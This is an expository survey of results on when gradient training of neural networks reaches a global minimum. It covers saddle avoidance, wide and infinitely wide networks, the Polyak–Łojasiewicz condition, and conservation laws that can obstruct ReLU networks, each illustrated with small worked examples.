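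Something similar happens when agents synchronise over a network. Each agent is a point on a sphere and moves along the surface towards its neighbours, with neighbours attracting each other equally. On a circle, this is the oscillator model. In *Almost Global Consensus on the n-Sphere* (2016), Markdahl, Thunberg and Gonçalves proved that, for any connected network, almost every start leads to agreement on the ordinary sphere and all higher-dimensional ones. They also ran 10,000 random starts on each of three networks. On the circle, 1,504, 2,173 and 2,126 runs failed to reach agreement, while every run on the sphere reached it.

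Six agents linked in a ring and spaced evenly around the equator show the difference. The pattern is stable if they can move only along the equator, but on the sphere we can push all six slightly north. Each is then drawn back towards the equator at a rate equal to its height, while its two neighbours together pull it north at twice that rate, so the height grows like e^t. Once all six are in the northern hemisphere, they come together. Agents that start exactly on the equator never leave it, so agreement is still not global.

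The general proof follows the same idea. Let c be the cosine of the angle between two linked agents, and measure disagreement by adding up 1 − c over all links. The agents follow the gradient flow of this quantity. At an equilibrium, push all the agents in one common direction, as far as the surface lets each of them move, and take the second derivative of the disagreement. Let d be the dimension of the space around the sphere. Over d perpendicular directions, these second derivatives add up to −2 times the sum over all links of

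(1 − c)(d − 2 − c).

For the ordinary sphere, d = 3, so each term is (1 − c)², which is positive unless the two agents already agree. Disagreement therefore curves downwards in at least one direction, so the equilibrium is unstable. For the circle, d = 2, and each term is −c(1 − c), which is negative when neighbours are less than a quarter turn apart, as they are in the stable twisted states.

*Synchronization on Riemannian manifolds* (Markdahl, 2019) treats agents in a ring as beads on a closed string that tends to shorten. A string wound around a circle cannot shrink to a point, but one around the equator of a sphere can slip off and do so. A space is *simply connected* if every closed loop in it can shrink to a point. Markdahl shows that on closed manifolds that are not simply connected, large rings of agents have stable states other than agreement. The rotation group is one such manifold,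 and in the 2016 simulations some runs on it failed for each of the three networks. Simple connectedness does not rule out such states, though. The surface of a peanut is simply connected, but a string around its waist is stuck because it would have to lengthen before it could slip off.

The same mathematics appears in an idealised model of a transformer, in which the tokens are points on a sphere and depth in the network plays the role of time. *Synchronization on circles and spheres with nonlinear interactions* (Criscitiello, Rebjock and colleagues, 2024) shows that on the ordinary sphere and higher-dimensional ones, the tokens merge into a single point from almost every starting arrangement. For the circle, the paper constructs an attraction between every pair of points that grows steadily as they get closer, but under which five or more points can still get trapped without merging.

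All these results on spheres assume that neighbours influence each other equally. Sidorenko and Thunberg (2026), in *Attracting Rotations Obstruct Almost-Global Consensus on Spheres over Strongly Connected Graphs*, drop that assumption and let agents update in discrete steps. In one example, four agents on a circle each follow the next one. A square formation of these agents turns by 30 degrees at every step and attracts all nearby formations. They construct similar rotating formations on the sphere for any group of six or more agents, so a positive volume of starting positions never reaches agreement there either.

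## 2016 to 2026: when gradient training is guaranteed to reach a global minimum

Sampling can estimate how often training succeeds, but it cannot show that it succeeds from every start. Since 2016, theorists have proved that gradient descent almost never ends at a saddle and that it can fit very wide networks to their training data from a typical random start. Boris Polyak had already shown in 1963 that gradient descent converges to the global minimisers from every start if the loss satisfies one strong condition. These results are the strongest reasons for optimism about training, although real networks only partly meet their assumptions.

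### Random starts avoid saddles

A saddle is *strict* if the loss curves downwards there in at least one direction, meaning that the loss's matrix of second derivatives has a negative eigenvalue at that point. Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues proved in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (2016) that gradient descent from a random start has zero probability of converging to any given strict saddle. They assume that the loss has continuous second derivatives, that its gradient changes at most L times as fast as the weights, and that the step size is below 1/L. If the loss also has only countably many saddles, all of them strict, and gradient descent converges, then it converges to a local minimiser with probability one.

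One of their examples is the loss x²/2 + y⁴/4 − y²/2, which has a saddle at the origin and minima at (0, 1) and (0, −1). If gradient descent starts on the x-axis, y stays at zero and x shrinks, so the iterates converge to the saddle. If it starts just off the axis, y moves away from zero at every step and the iterates converge to one of the minima.

The proof begins near a saddle, where the starting points from which gradient descent stays nearby and converges to the saddle lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the space, so they have zero volume. From further away, gradient descent converges to the saddle only if it lands on that surface after some number of steps. With a step size below 1/L, each step is a smooth map with a smooth inverse, and the inverse takes sets of zero volume to sets of zero volume. The starting points that land on the surface after any given number of steps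 therefore have zero volume, and combining these sets over all numbers of steps still gives zero volume.

Later work relaxed the assumptions. *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016) covers saddles that form continuous sets, and *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points* (2017) covers several other optimisers, such as mirror descent. Both papers still restrict how fast the gradient may change. In *Non-Singularity of the Gradient Descent Map for Neural Networks* (2025), Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar say that neural networks almost never meet the usual restriction. They prove the step about zero volume without it, for networks built from fully connected, convolutional or attention layers, with any data and almost every step size.

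They also show that an unlucky step size can leave gradient descent stuck at a local maximum. Let the loss be θ⁴/2 − 3θ² + 8 for θ between −2 and 2, and θ² elsewhere. Outside that interval the slope is 2θ, so a step of size 0.5 takes every such θ to 0. This is a local maximum, where the slope is zero, so the iterates stay there. With step size 0.25, the first step moves the same starting points only halfway to 0, so they remain spread out.

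The word "strict" also matters. The loss x⁴/4 + x³/3 has its minimum at −1, but its slope and curvature are both zero at 0. Its gradient flow, x′ = −x²(x + 1), converges to 0 instead of −1 from every positive starting point, which is half the line.

A guarantee that gradient descent avoids saddles also doesn't limit how long training takes. *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* (Petit, Poon and Peyré, 2026) cites a proof that gradient descent can need time exponential in the depth of the network, even with one neuron per layer and no nonlinearity. Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues note that stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which estimates the gradient from a random part of the data, keeps moving instead of settling at a point when its step size is constant, though it spends most of its time near points of zero gradient.

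When a loss has saddles, the most one can hope for is that gradient flow reaches a global minimum from almost every starting point. Downhill's *Gradient flows and the Łojasiewicz inequality, with an application to higher-order criticality*, a post on an optimisation blog, proves that every saddle of a real-analytic loss (one that equals its power series near each point) has a gradient-flow path leading into it.

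### Two neurons that start alike

In a neural network, such paths arise whenever two hidden neurons start with the same weights. A hidden neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed *activation function* to it. Take a network with one input x, two hidden neurons and the output

s(w₁x) + s(w₂x),  s(z) = log(1 + e^z).

The function s, called softplus, is a smoothed version of the ReLU activation max(0, z). Suppose the target output is 1.627 at both x = 1 and x = −1. The weights (1, −1) produce this output to three decimals, and so do (−1, 1), because swapping the neurons doesn't change the output.

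Now start with both weights at 0.5. The network outputs 1.948 at x = 1 and 0.948 at x = −1, so the errors are 0.322 and −0.678. If the loss is half the sum of the squared errors, its slope in each weight is

0.322 × 0.622 + 0.678 × 0.378 = 0.456,

where 0.622 and 0.378 are the slopes of s at 0.5 and −0.5. A step of size 0.5 moves both weights to 0.272. The weights are still equal, so their next gradients are equal too, and no number of steps can separate them. Both weights shrink to 0, where the network outputs 1.386 at both inputs and the loss is 0.058. The two neurons act as a single neuron counted twice, and one such neuron cannot fit these data.

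The only critical points are the two global minimisers and a strict saddle at (0, 0). Gradient flow reaches (1, −1) from every starting point with w₁ > w₂, and (−1, 1) from every starting point with w₁ < w₂. It fails only from points on the line w₁ = w₂, which has zero area. Near this line, the flow succeeds but is slow. From (0.001, −0.001), for example, it takes about 38 units of time to reach (0.1, −0.1).

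The same thing happens in larger networks. If two neurons in a layer have equal incoming weights and equal outgoing weights, swapping them leaves the network unchanged, so they receive equal gradients and their weights stay equal throughout training. This is one reason engineers draw starting weights at random. In ReLU networks, gradient flow conserves other quantities, which can prevent a positive volume of starting weights from reaching the optimum.

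### Bad local minima in small networks

Training that avoids saddles leads to a local minimum, which may be a bad one. Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, showed that networks that add up the outputs of k ReLU neurons can have bad local minima, which several groups in the 2010s had hoped to rule out for simple networks. The target was another such network, with k perpendicular weight vectors of length 1, so a loss of zero was attainable. The inputs followed a Gaussian distribution, and the loss was averaged over all possible inputs, so the bad minima were not caused by a lack of data.

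Bad local minima exist for every k from 6 to 20. To prove this, Safran and Shamir ran gradient descent until it almost stopped at a loss well above zero. They then used guaranteed-precision arithmetic to check that the gradient was tiny and that the loss curved upwards in every direction. A bound on the third derivatives ensures that a true local minimum lies close by, in practice within two millionths. Such a minimum attracts all nearby starts, so its basin has positive volume, unlike the line of equal weights.

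They also ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starts for each combination of network and target size. The share of runs that got stuck was high and grew with k. Giving the trained network one more neuron than the target made failures much rarer, although bad minima still existed for k = 8 and for every k from 10 to 19. No run got stuck when the trained network had two or more extra neurons, for networks of up to 20 neurons. Modern networks have far more neurons, so the experiments are now mainly of historical interest, but they pointed theorists towards large width.

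### Very wide networks stay near their starting weights

Suppose a network has n training examples. Collect its errors on them in a vector r, and let the loss be |r|²/2. Let J be the matrix that says how each output changes with each weight. Under gradient flow the weights move with velocity −Jᵀr, so the errors obey

r′ = −Kr,  K = JJᵀ.

If the smallest eigenvalue of K stays above some μ > 0, the errors shrink at least as fast as e^(−μt), and the weights move a total distance of at most |r₀|/√μ, where r₀ is the initial error vector. To prove convergence, it is therefore enough to show that the smallest eigenvalue stays above μ within that distance of the initial weights.

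Width provides this control. One example is a network with m hidden neurons, no activation function and the output (u₁v₁ + … + u_m v_m)/√m, where uᵢ and vᵢ are the incoming and outgoing weights of neuron i. It is trained on one example, with input 1 and target 1. Every uᵢ starts at 1, half of the vᵢ start at 1 and the other half start at −1, so the output starts at 0 and K, which is a single number here, starts at 2. With 100 neurons, each weight moves by about 0.05 during training and K rises to 2.01. With 10,000 neurons, each weight moves by about 0.005 and K rises only to 2.0001. The weight vector as a whole moves about 0.71 in both cases.

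Theorists have proved similar results for sufficiently wide deep ReLU networks, including convolutional ones. In this regime, called *lazy training*, the network behaves like its linear approximation around the starting weights. Petit and colleagues point out that its features then barely change during training, whereas networks in practice learn new ones. The proofs also tend to require networks that are much wider than those engineers use and that fit their training data exactly, which large language models do not appear to do.

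The starting weights must make K positive definite, however wide the network is. In the example, K is zero if all weights start at zero, and the weights then never change. If all the neurons in a one-layer network start alike, every neuron has the same columns in J, so K has a zero eigenvalue whenever there are more training examples than weights attached to a single neuron.

### Infinitely wide networks

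A different way of taking the width to infinity lets the neurons' weights change substantially during training. Here the output of a network with one hidden layer is an average over its neurons, each with input weights θ and output weight w. With infinitely many neurons, a distribution over pairs (w, θ) describes the network. The output is linear in this distribution, so a loss that is convex in the output is also convex in the distribution, even though it is not convex in the weights.

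In 2018 Chizat and Bach proved that, for certain networks of this kind, if the starting distribution covers the space of possible neurons densely enough, gradient flow can converge only to a global minimiser. Petit and colleagues extend the result to more activation functions (including GELU, which is common in language models), networks with several outputs, and a single layer of attention. They also correct one of the earlier proofs by adding an assumption.

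Their argument is by contradiction. Suppose training converges to a distribution that is not a global minimiser. Because the loss is convex in the distribution, adding a small amount of some neuron (w, θ) would lower it. Let G(w, θ) be the rate at which the loss changes when we add such neurons. Along the path of each neuron,

(|w|²/2)′ = −G(w, θ),

so a neuron that would lower the loss has a growing output weight. Petit and colleagues construct an *escape region*, a set of neurons for which G stays below some −η however long training continues near the supposed limit. The squared output weights of these neurons then grow at a rate of at least 2η. If the starting distribution puts some neurons near every possible (w, θ), a positive fraction of them are in the escape region, and the average squared weight grows without limit. But convergence, in the sense used here, keeps that average bounded,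 so the supposed limit is impossible.

The theorem assumes, but does not prove, that training converges. The escape regions also require technical conditions that Petit and colleagues could not verify for networks in general. They show that if the infinite network converges, a finite network's final loss comes arbitrarily close to the lowest possible value once the network is wide enough and its starting weights approximate the required distribution. They give no formula for the necessary width. They add that there is still no general theory of global convergence for finite nonlinear networks from arbitrary starting weights.

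The starting distribution has to be spread out because neurons that all start at the same (w, θ) keep identical parameters throughout training, even if there are infinitely many of them.

### A condition that covers every start

The Polyak–Łojasiewicz or *PŁ condition* does guarantee convergence from every start. It requires a number μ > 0 such that

|∇L|² ≥ 2μ(L − L*)

at every point, where L is now the loss, ∇L its gradient and L* its lowest value. Any point with zero gradient must then have the lowest loss, so there are no bad local minima and no saddles. Under gradient flow the loss falls at the rate |∇L|², so its excess over L* shrinks at least as fast as e^(−2μt).

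The path also has finite length. The square root of L − L* falls at a rate of at least √(μ/2) times the speed of the weights, so the length is at most √(2(L₀ − L*)/μ), where L₀ is the initial loss. Every path therefore converges to a minimiser.

The condition does not require the loss to be convex. For example, L = (y − x²)²/2 satisfies

|∇L|² = (1 + 4x²)(y − x²)² ≥ 2L,

so the condition holds with μ = 1. The minimisers form the parabola y = x². Along the line y = 1, this loss is twice the double well (x² − 1)²/4. In the plane, the parabola joins the two valley floors, and no start gets stuck.

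Boumal, Criscitiello and Rebjock (2026), in *Smooth, globally Polyak–Łojasiewicz functions are nonlinear least-squares*, show how restrictive the condition is. If a smooth loss on Euclidean space satisfies it everywhere, then

L(x) = L* + |φ(x)|²

for some smooth map φ whose derivative has full rank everywhere. In the example, φ is (y − x²)/√2. The minimisers form a single connected, contractible set S without corners or edges. If S is closed and bounded, it is a single point, and the loss is then an ordinary bowl |z|² in distorted coordinates.

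The proof uses the *end-point map* π, which sends each starting point to the minimiser that its gradient flow reaches. This map is continuous. Paths that start close to S are short because the excess loss there is small, so nearby starting points end near one another. Paths that start elsewhere get close to S in finite time, and their position at that time depends continuously on the starting point.

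To contract S to one of its points p, move each point y of S along a straight line towards p and follow the flow from wherever it is:

H(s, y) = π((1 − s)y + sp).

The straight line from a point of S to p may leave S, but π maps it back into S. At s = 0 no point has moved, because π fixes minimisers, and at s = 1 every point has reached p. So S is contractible, like the basin of a stable equilibrium. Smoothness also makes S a manifold. The only contractible closed manifold is a single point, so if S is closed and bounded, it contains exactly one minimiser.

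Boumal and colleagues obtain the sum of squares by grouping starting points according to the minimiser they reach. Each group is a stretched copy of a Euclidean space and contains just one minimiser, so a change of coordinates turns the loss on it into |z|². Because S is contractible, these coordinates can be chosen consistently across the groups, and one map φ works for the whole space.

Ben Nejma (2025), in *Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality is essentially no more general than strong convexity*, independently proved that a bounded set of minimisers must be a single point, assuming only continuous second derivatives. Some smoothness is necessary, because the function that is zero between −1 and 1 and equals (|x| − 1)² elsewhere satisfies the inequality, but every point in [−1, 1] is a minimiser. Its second derivative jumps at −1 and 1.

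### Why networks fail the condition globally

The identical-neuron example rules out the PŁ condition for most network losses. If the condition held everywhere, gradient training would reach the lowest loss from every starting point. But if all the neurons in each hidden layer start with identical weights, they stay identical throughout training, and the network behaves like one with a single neuron per hidden layer. So whenever such a single-neuron network cannot match the lowest loss of the full network, the full network's loss violates the condition somewhere, however wide the network is.

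The softplus example also fails for a topological reason. Its two minimisers, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), do not form a connected set. Safran and Shamir's target networks have k! minimisers, one for each ordering of the neurons, or 720 when k = 6. Networks with spare neurons can have connected sets of minimisers, but the argument from identical neurons still applies.

Sontag (2026), in *Smooth globally PŁ functions are nonlinear least-squares*, notes that even a small logistic regression can violate the PŁ condition. The loss log(1 + e^k) + log(1 + e^(−2k)) grows without limit in both directions, while its slope approaches 1 on the right and −2 on the left. The squared slope is therefore bounded and cannot stay above a fixed multiple μ of the loss's height above its minimum. Sontag lets μ depend on that height, which covers this example, and proves that the structure theorem still holds. Gradient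 training still reaches a minimiser from every start under this weaker condition, so networks with identical neurons violate it too.

Results on wide networks use a local version of the PŁ condition. If the smallest eigenvalue of K stays above μ in a ball around the starting weights, the condition holds in that ball, with the same μ and a lowest loss of zero. If the ball also contains the whole training path, training converges exponentially. This guarantee does not cover starting weights outside the ball, such as those with identical neurons.

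A local condition also does not constrain the overall shape of the set of minimisers. The loss (x² + y² − 1)² is lowest on a circle, and it satisfies the PŁ condition with μ = 2 at every point at least 1/2 from the origin. The condition cannot hold on the whole plane, because the set of minimisers would then be contractible, and a circle is not. It fails at the origin, where the loss has a local maximum and gradient descent started there never moves.

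### Two minimisers with no saddle between them

One might hope that it is enough for every critical point to be a global minimiser, a property known as *invexity*. Boumal and colleagues give a counterexample:

L(x, y) = (x²y − x − 1)² + (x² − 1)².

The loss is P² + Q², where P = x²y − x − 1 and Q = x² − 1. Its slope in y is 2x²P, so at a critical point either x = 0 or P = 0. If x = 0, then P = −1 and the slope in x is 2, so the point is not critical. If P = 0 and x is not zero, the slope in x is 4xQ, which is zero only at x = 1 and x = −1. The critical points are therefore (1, 2) and (−1, 0), and the loss is zero at both.

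The loss therefore has no bad local minima, saddles or maxima, but gradient flow must still fail to reach a minimiser from some starting points. As in the double well, the two minimisers have disjoint open basins of attraction, which cannot cover the whole plane because it is connected.

We can find such a start on the segment between (−1/3, 6) and (1/2, 6). At both points P is zero and the loss is below 1. The loss is 2 everywhere on the line x = 0, so the descent paths from these points can't cross that line. Every set of the form L ≤ c with c < 1 is bounded, so neither path can escape to infinity. The path from the left point therefore ends at (−1, 0), and the path from the right point ends at (1, 2). Some start between the two points, close to x = 0.07, reaches neither minimum.

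The path from that start runs off to infinity because there is no other critical point where it could converge. It follows a ridge near x = 1/(2y), with y growing roughly like the cube root of 3t/2. After a million units of time, y is only about 114 and the loss is still just above 2. In effect, the saddle expected between two minima has moved out to infinity. Ruling this out requires knowing that paths stay bounded or, as the PŁ condition ensures, that the gradient cannot approach zero while the loss is still high.

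### Many models with the same training loss

Even when training reaches the lowest loss from every starting point, different starting points can produce models that give different outputs on new inputs. Suppose a model has two weights and outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the only training example has x₁ = x₂ = 1 and target 1. The loss (w₁ + w₂ − 1)²/2 satisfies the PŁ condition with μ = 2, so gradient flow reaches a global minimum from every starting point. It changes both weights by equal amounts, so it takes (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5) and (1, −1) to (1.5, −0.5). Both models fit the training example exactly, but for the new input x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1, the first outputs 0.5 and the second outputs −0.5.

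The structure theorem shows that this is typical of the PŁ condition. If there is more than one minimiser, the starting points that lead to any particular one have zero volume. None of the minimisers is asymptotically stable, because a small push along S moves the weights to another minimiser and training does not bring them back. The guarantee covers only the value of the loss, and which minimiser training reaches depends on the starting point and the optimiser.

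This choice affects performance in practice. Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar describe experiments from 2018 in which Wu and colleagues trained a model by ordinary gradient descent until it converged, then switched to stochastic gradient descent. The model usually moved to a different minimum that performed better on new data.

A convergence theorem also takes the loss as given. If the people who rate a language model's answers prefer confident mistakes to honest doubt, a model that minimises the resulting loss will make confident mistakes. If their ratings are sound but cover only some kinds of request, several models can get the same ratings and still respond differently to other requests. Even if training reached a global minimum from every starting point, whether the model behaves as its designers want would still depend on what the loss measures and which minimiser training finds.

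## 2024 to 2026: ReLU networks whose starting weights put the optimum out of reach

In the softplus example, training fails only from starting weights on a line, which a random draw almost surely misses. A ReLU network can fail from a whole region of starting weights. The space of all weights is contractible, but gradient flow confines each run to a surface that can be disconnected. If the best weights lie on a different piece of the surface from the starting weights, training cannot reach them. In *Topological obstruction to the training of shallow ReLU neural networks*, Nurisso, Leroy and Vaccarino (2024) worked out when this happens.

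### Two starts that compute the same function

One hidden neuron is enough to show the effect. Let its input weight be w and its output weight v, so that the network outputs v·max(0, wx). There is one training example, with x = 1 and target −1, and the loss is half the squared error. While w is positive, gradient flow gives

w′ = −(vw + 1)v,  v′ = −(vw + 1)w.

The starting weights (w, v) = (1, 1.1) and (1.1, 1) give the same function, with output 1.1 at x = 1. This output is too high, so both weights fall. If training starts at (1, 1.1), w reaches 0 while v is still about 0.46. The network then outputs 0, and training stops with a loss of 1/2 because the loss is the same for all w ≤ 0. If training starts at (1.1, 1), v reaches 0 while w is still about 0.46. Then v becomes negative, w rises again, and the weights converge to about (1.05, −0.95), where the loss is zero.

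Every start with v > w > 0 fails, and every start with w > v > 0 succeeds. The two equations imply that w² − v² never changes. It is −0.21 for the run that fails and +0.21 for the run that succeeds.

### The conserved quantity

A two-layer ReLU network with one output computes

v₁max(0, w₁·x) + … + v_l max(0, w_l·x),

where w_k is the vector of input weights of hidden neuron k and v_k is its output weight. For any α > 0, multiplying w_k by α and dividing v_k by α leaves the output unchanged for every input. This is the network's *rescaling symmetry*. The loss does not change with α either, so its derivative at α = 1 is zero:

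w_k·∂L/∂w_k − v_k ∂L/∂v_k = 0.

Under gradient flow, each weight moves at minus its own partial derivative, so

(|w_k|² − v_k²)′ = −2(w_k·∂L/∂w_k − v_k ∂L/∂v_k) = 0.

Each hidden neuron therefore has a constant c_k = |w_k|² − v_k², set by its starting weights. The argument works for any data and any loss that depends on the weights only through the network's output. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli found this law for linear networks in 2013, and Du, Hu and Lee extended it to deep ReLU networks in 2018.

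Nguyen and Montúfar (2026), in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, show that a continuous symmetry produces a conservation law, at least locally, when the direction in which it moves the weights is the gradient of some function. Rescaling meets this condition because it moves a neuron's weights in the direction (w, −v), which is the gradient of (|w|² − v²)/2. But not every continuous symmetry produces a conservation law. In a linear network with two 2×2 weight matrices, they count four independent symmetries but only three conservation laws.

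### How the surface falls into pieces

Suppose a neuron has the constant −0.1. Then v² = |w|² + 0.1, so |v| is always at least √0.1, or about 0.32. Since v changes continuously, it can never change sign. For a neuron with two inputs, the possible weights form a hyperboloid with two separate sheets, one with positive v and one with negative v. If the constant is positive, the hyperboloid is a single sheet shaped like a cooling tower, and v can pass through zero.

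A constant of zero gives a double cone whose halves meet at the origin. This surface is connected, but gradient flow cannot cross from one half to the other, and so v cannot change sign, because gradient flow cannot reach the origin in finite time. *Hyperbolic Aware Minimization* (2025) gives an example with one neuron, one input and a constant of zero. Of the four combinations of starting signs, gradient flow learns the target from only one, in which the input weight is positive and the output weight has the same sign as the target's.

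If k neurons have negative constants and the network has more than one input, the surface has 2^k pieces, one for each pattern of signs of those neurons' output weights. Many of these pieces are equivalent, because swapping two neurons does not change the function, and rescaling can then return the network to the original surface by restoring the constant at each position. Only the number of positive output weights among the k neurons matters. This number ranges from 0 to k, so ten such neurons give 1,024 pieces but only 11 non-equivalent ones.

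The obstruction disappears when the network has at least two inputs and two outputs. The squared output weights of a neuron with constant −0.1 must then sum to at least 0.1, so one weight can pass through zero while another is large enough. With a single input and no bias, a positive constant fixes the sign of the input weight. Adding a bias (a constant term inside the max) removes this restriction because it acts as a second input, but it does not remove the obstruction when there is only one output.

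Small changes to the starting weights can determine which case applies. A neuron whose input weight vector and output weight both have size 1 has the constant 0. Shrinking the input weights by about 2.5% and enlarging the output weight by the same factor makes the constant −0.1, and doing the reverse makes it +0.1. The network computes the same function in all three cases, but the output weight can change sign only when the constant is +0.1. We therefore cannot tell from the starting loss whether the optimum is within reach.

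### Obstructed and free starts in experiments

Nurisso and colleagues trained a network with two hidden neurons and no biases to output −(x₁ + x₂) on 8,000 random points in the unit square. They drew the starting weights at random, then rescaled each neuron to make its constant 0.1 or −0.1. With a step size of 0.01, the constants changed by less than 1% during training.

In the obstructed run, both constants were −0.1 and both output weights started positive. This network can never produce a negative output, so its best possible fit is zero everywhere, with a mean squared error of 7/6. As expected, it fitted the target poorly. In the free run, both output weights again started positive, but one neuron had the constant +0.1. That neuron's output weight crossed zero, and the network learned the target.

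They ran a more realistic test on a standard breast cancer dataset, where the task is to classify cases into two groups. They trained networks with 2 to 9 hidden neurons, varied how many had positive constants, and ran 100 random starts for each setting. The average test loss fell as the number of neurons with positive constants rose. The loss depended on this number, not on its share of the total, so adding neurons with negative constants did not make up for having too few with positive ones.

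Output weights all stuck with the same sign cannot explain much of this, because nine neurons with random signs all agree in only one start in 256. Having some neurons of each sign may still not be enough if the task needs more of one kind. The constant also affects how much a neuron learns through its input weights versus its output weight, so the averages do not isolate the effect of fixed signs.

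### Bottlenecks in deeper networks

In a deeper network, each hidden neuron still has a constant, the sum of its squared incoming weights minus the sum of its squared outgoing weights. But a weight between two hidden neurons appears in both their constants, so one cannot treat the neurons separately. *Topology and Geometry of the Learning Space of ReLU Networks* (Nurisso, Leroy and colleagues, 2026) solves the problem for any feedforward network, including those in which connections skip layers or are missing.

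They treat each squared weight as the amount of fluid flowing along a connection. A neuron's constant is then the amount it takes in minus the amount it passes on. The surface is connected exactly when, after any single connection is removed, some flow through the others still gives every neuron its constant. This is because a weight has to pass through zero to change sign, and a connection with zero weight carries no flow.

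Only a *bottleneck*, a hidden neuron with a single incoming or a single outgoing connection, can make this impossible. Take a bottleneck with one outgoing connection, together with some neurons whose signals can reach the output only through it. Choose the group so that every connection from its other members leads to a member of the group. When we add up the group's constants, the weights inside the group cancel, which leaves

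(sum of squared weights entering the group) − (squared outgoing weight of the bottleneck).

If this total is negative, the outgoing weight can never be zero, so its sign is fixed. The surface is connected exactly when no such total is negative and the mirror-image condition holds for bottlenecks with one incoming connection. In a fully connected network with several inputs and several neurons in every hidden layer, bottlenecks occur only if there is a single output, and they are then the neurons of the last hidden layer. The surface of such a single-output network is connected exactly when none of these neurons has a negative constant.

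To test the theorem, Nurisso and colleagues built a network with three hidden neurons whose constants are θ² − 6, 1 and 3, where θ is the starting value of one weight. The constants add up to θ² − 2, which is negative if θ is below √2. A negative total prevents the bottleneck's outgoing weight from changing sign, even though the bottleneck's own constant, 3, suggests that it can. The target was again −(x₁ + x₂), which requires a negative outgoing weight. With θ = 1, the total is −1, the outgoing weight stays at least 1 in size, and training failed. With θ = √3, the total is +1, and training succeeded.

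The same failure occurred in larger networks with one output. A network with ten layers and half a million weights could not learn to add two numbers when the neurons in its last hidden layer started with negative constants and negative output weights. Smaller networks that started this way failed to tell handwritten digits below 5 from the rest, and cats from dogs. Runs that differed only in the starting output weights of the last hidden layer succeeded. Depth therefore does not remove the obstruction, but because the experimenters chose the bad starting weights on purpose, the runs do not measure how often it would occur by chance.

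### How often random starts are obstructed

In a two-layer network, a neuron has a negative constant if the magnitude of its output weight exceeds the length of its input weight vector. This is unlikely when there are many inputs, because every input weight adds its square to the squared length of the vector. Nurisso and colleagues derive the probability for two common ways of drawing the starting weights. *Kaiming initialisation*, which engineers often use for ReLU networks, gives each weight a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs its neuron receives. *Xavier initialisation* uses a variance of 2 divided by the sum of the layer's inputs and outputs.

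Their formulas give these probabilities that a network with 100 hidden neurons has at least one with a negative constant:

| Inputs | Initialisation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Kaiming | 63% |
| 10 | Kaiming | about 1 in 6,000 |
| 10 | Xavier | 72% |

The optimum can still be reachable when the surface is disconnected. In the two cases with a high probability, the expected number of neurons with negative constants is about one in 100, and the others can still change the signs of their output weights. With two inputs and Kaiming initialisation, the expected number stays close to one however wide the network is. A network with far more neurons than the task needs should therefore rarely be obstructed. A simple safeguard is to rescale the neurons before training so that every constant is positive, which leaves the network's function unchanged.

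Even very wide networks can fail to reach a global minimum, although theorists have proved that some converge to one. *Early alignment in two-layer networks training is a two-edged sword* (2024) gives an example with three training points in which gradient flow from small starting weights misses the global minimum even with infinitely many neurons. This happens because the neurons line up with a few directions early in training.

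### What happens when the conservation law fails

The law holds exactly only for gradient flow on a loss without a penalty on the weights. A gradient descent step of size h changes a neuron's constant by

h²(|∂L/∂w|² − (∂L/∂v)²),

so over a fixed training time the total drift is roughly proportional to h. A large step can also carry a weight straight across zero. Both papers by Nurisso and colleagues note that Adam does not obey the law and that penalties on the weights break it.

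The optimum can remain out of reach even when training breaks the conservation law. Weight decay, for example, pulls both weights towards zero by adding −λw to w′ and −λv to v′, so c is no longer constant and obeys c′ = −2λc. If c starts negative, it moves towards zero but stays negative, and v still cannot change sign under the flow. The gap around zero does narrow, so a finite step can cross it more easily. Adam's first step moves all weights by about the same amount. If both weights in the one-neuron example kept falling at equal speed, v − w would stay constant instead of w² − v², and the start (1, 1.1) would still fail because w would reach zero first.

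In language models, similar laws hold for the attention layers, which determine how much each token draws on the others. In a standard attention layer, a query matrix Q and a key matrix K affect the output only through the product QKᵀ, and gradient flow keeps QᵀQ − KᵀK constant. Nguyen and Montúfar trained a small six-layer language model on Shakespeare for 20,000 steps of stochastic gradient descent, without weight decay. The laws held approximately while the model learned, but less well in some blocks of weights as training went on.

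These conservation laws restrict training, but they do not always split the space into pieces. In ReLU networks with several outputs, the laws hold and the space can stay connected. A language model has an output for every possible next token, so its neurons are not normally bottlenecks. Models with GELU activations also lack the exact rescaling symmetry, and training with Adam breaks the conservation law even in models that have that symmetry. The obstruction in ReLU networks is therefore not evidence that large language models have starting weights from which training cannot succeed.

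Signs can matter in large networks for other reasons. Gadhikar, Jacobs and colleagues (2025), in *Sign-In to the Lottery*, studied ResNet-50, an image classifier, with 90% of its weights removed. With one standard method of choosing which weights to keep, the trained network was 74.7% accurate. When they kept only the choice of weights and the learned signs, drew new random sizes and retrained, accuracy was 74.9%. With the learned sizes and random signs, it was 70.9%. But many signs changed when they trained the sparse networks from random weights, so fixed signs do not explain the gap. Those signs kept changing late in training, whereas signs in the better networks settled early.

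Gadhikar and colleagues made it easier for each weight θ to change sign by replacing it with a product of two trainable numbers. Under gradient flow, θ then moves at the rate −√(θ² + β) ∂L/∂θ, where β is a positive number set by the starting values. This improved sparse training, but the networks remained less accurate than those that start with all their weights and lose some of them during training.

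### Barriers between minima

*Topological Obstructions in Neural Networks' Learning* (Barannikov, Voronkova and colleagues, 2020) uses "topological obstruction" in another sense, for the barriers that separate a local minimum from points of lower loss. Each path from the minimum to such a point has a highest loss, and the barrier's height is the lowest of these values minus the loss at the minimum. In the tilted double well, the loss is about 0.097 at the bottom of the worse valley and about 0.255 at the top of the hump, so the barrier is about 0.16 high.

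To estimate barriers in real networks, they trained ten copies of each network, joined each pair of minima by a path, and lowered the loss along the path with gradient steps perpendicular to it. They compared fully connected networks with 2 to 8 layers on images of digits and clothing, and convolutional networks of different sizes on small colour photographs. Barriers were lower in deeper or wider networks. These estimates apply to the minima that training found, and a better path could give a lower barrier. *Loss barcode* (Barannikov, Voronkova and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the paper, reports the same trend and adds experiments on transformers and text.

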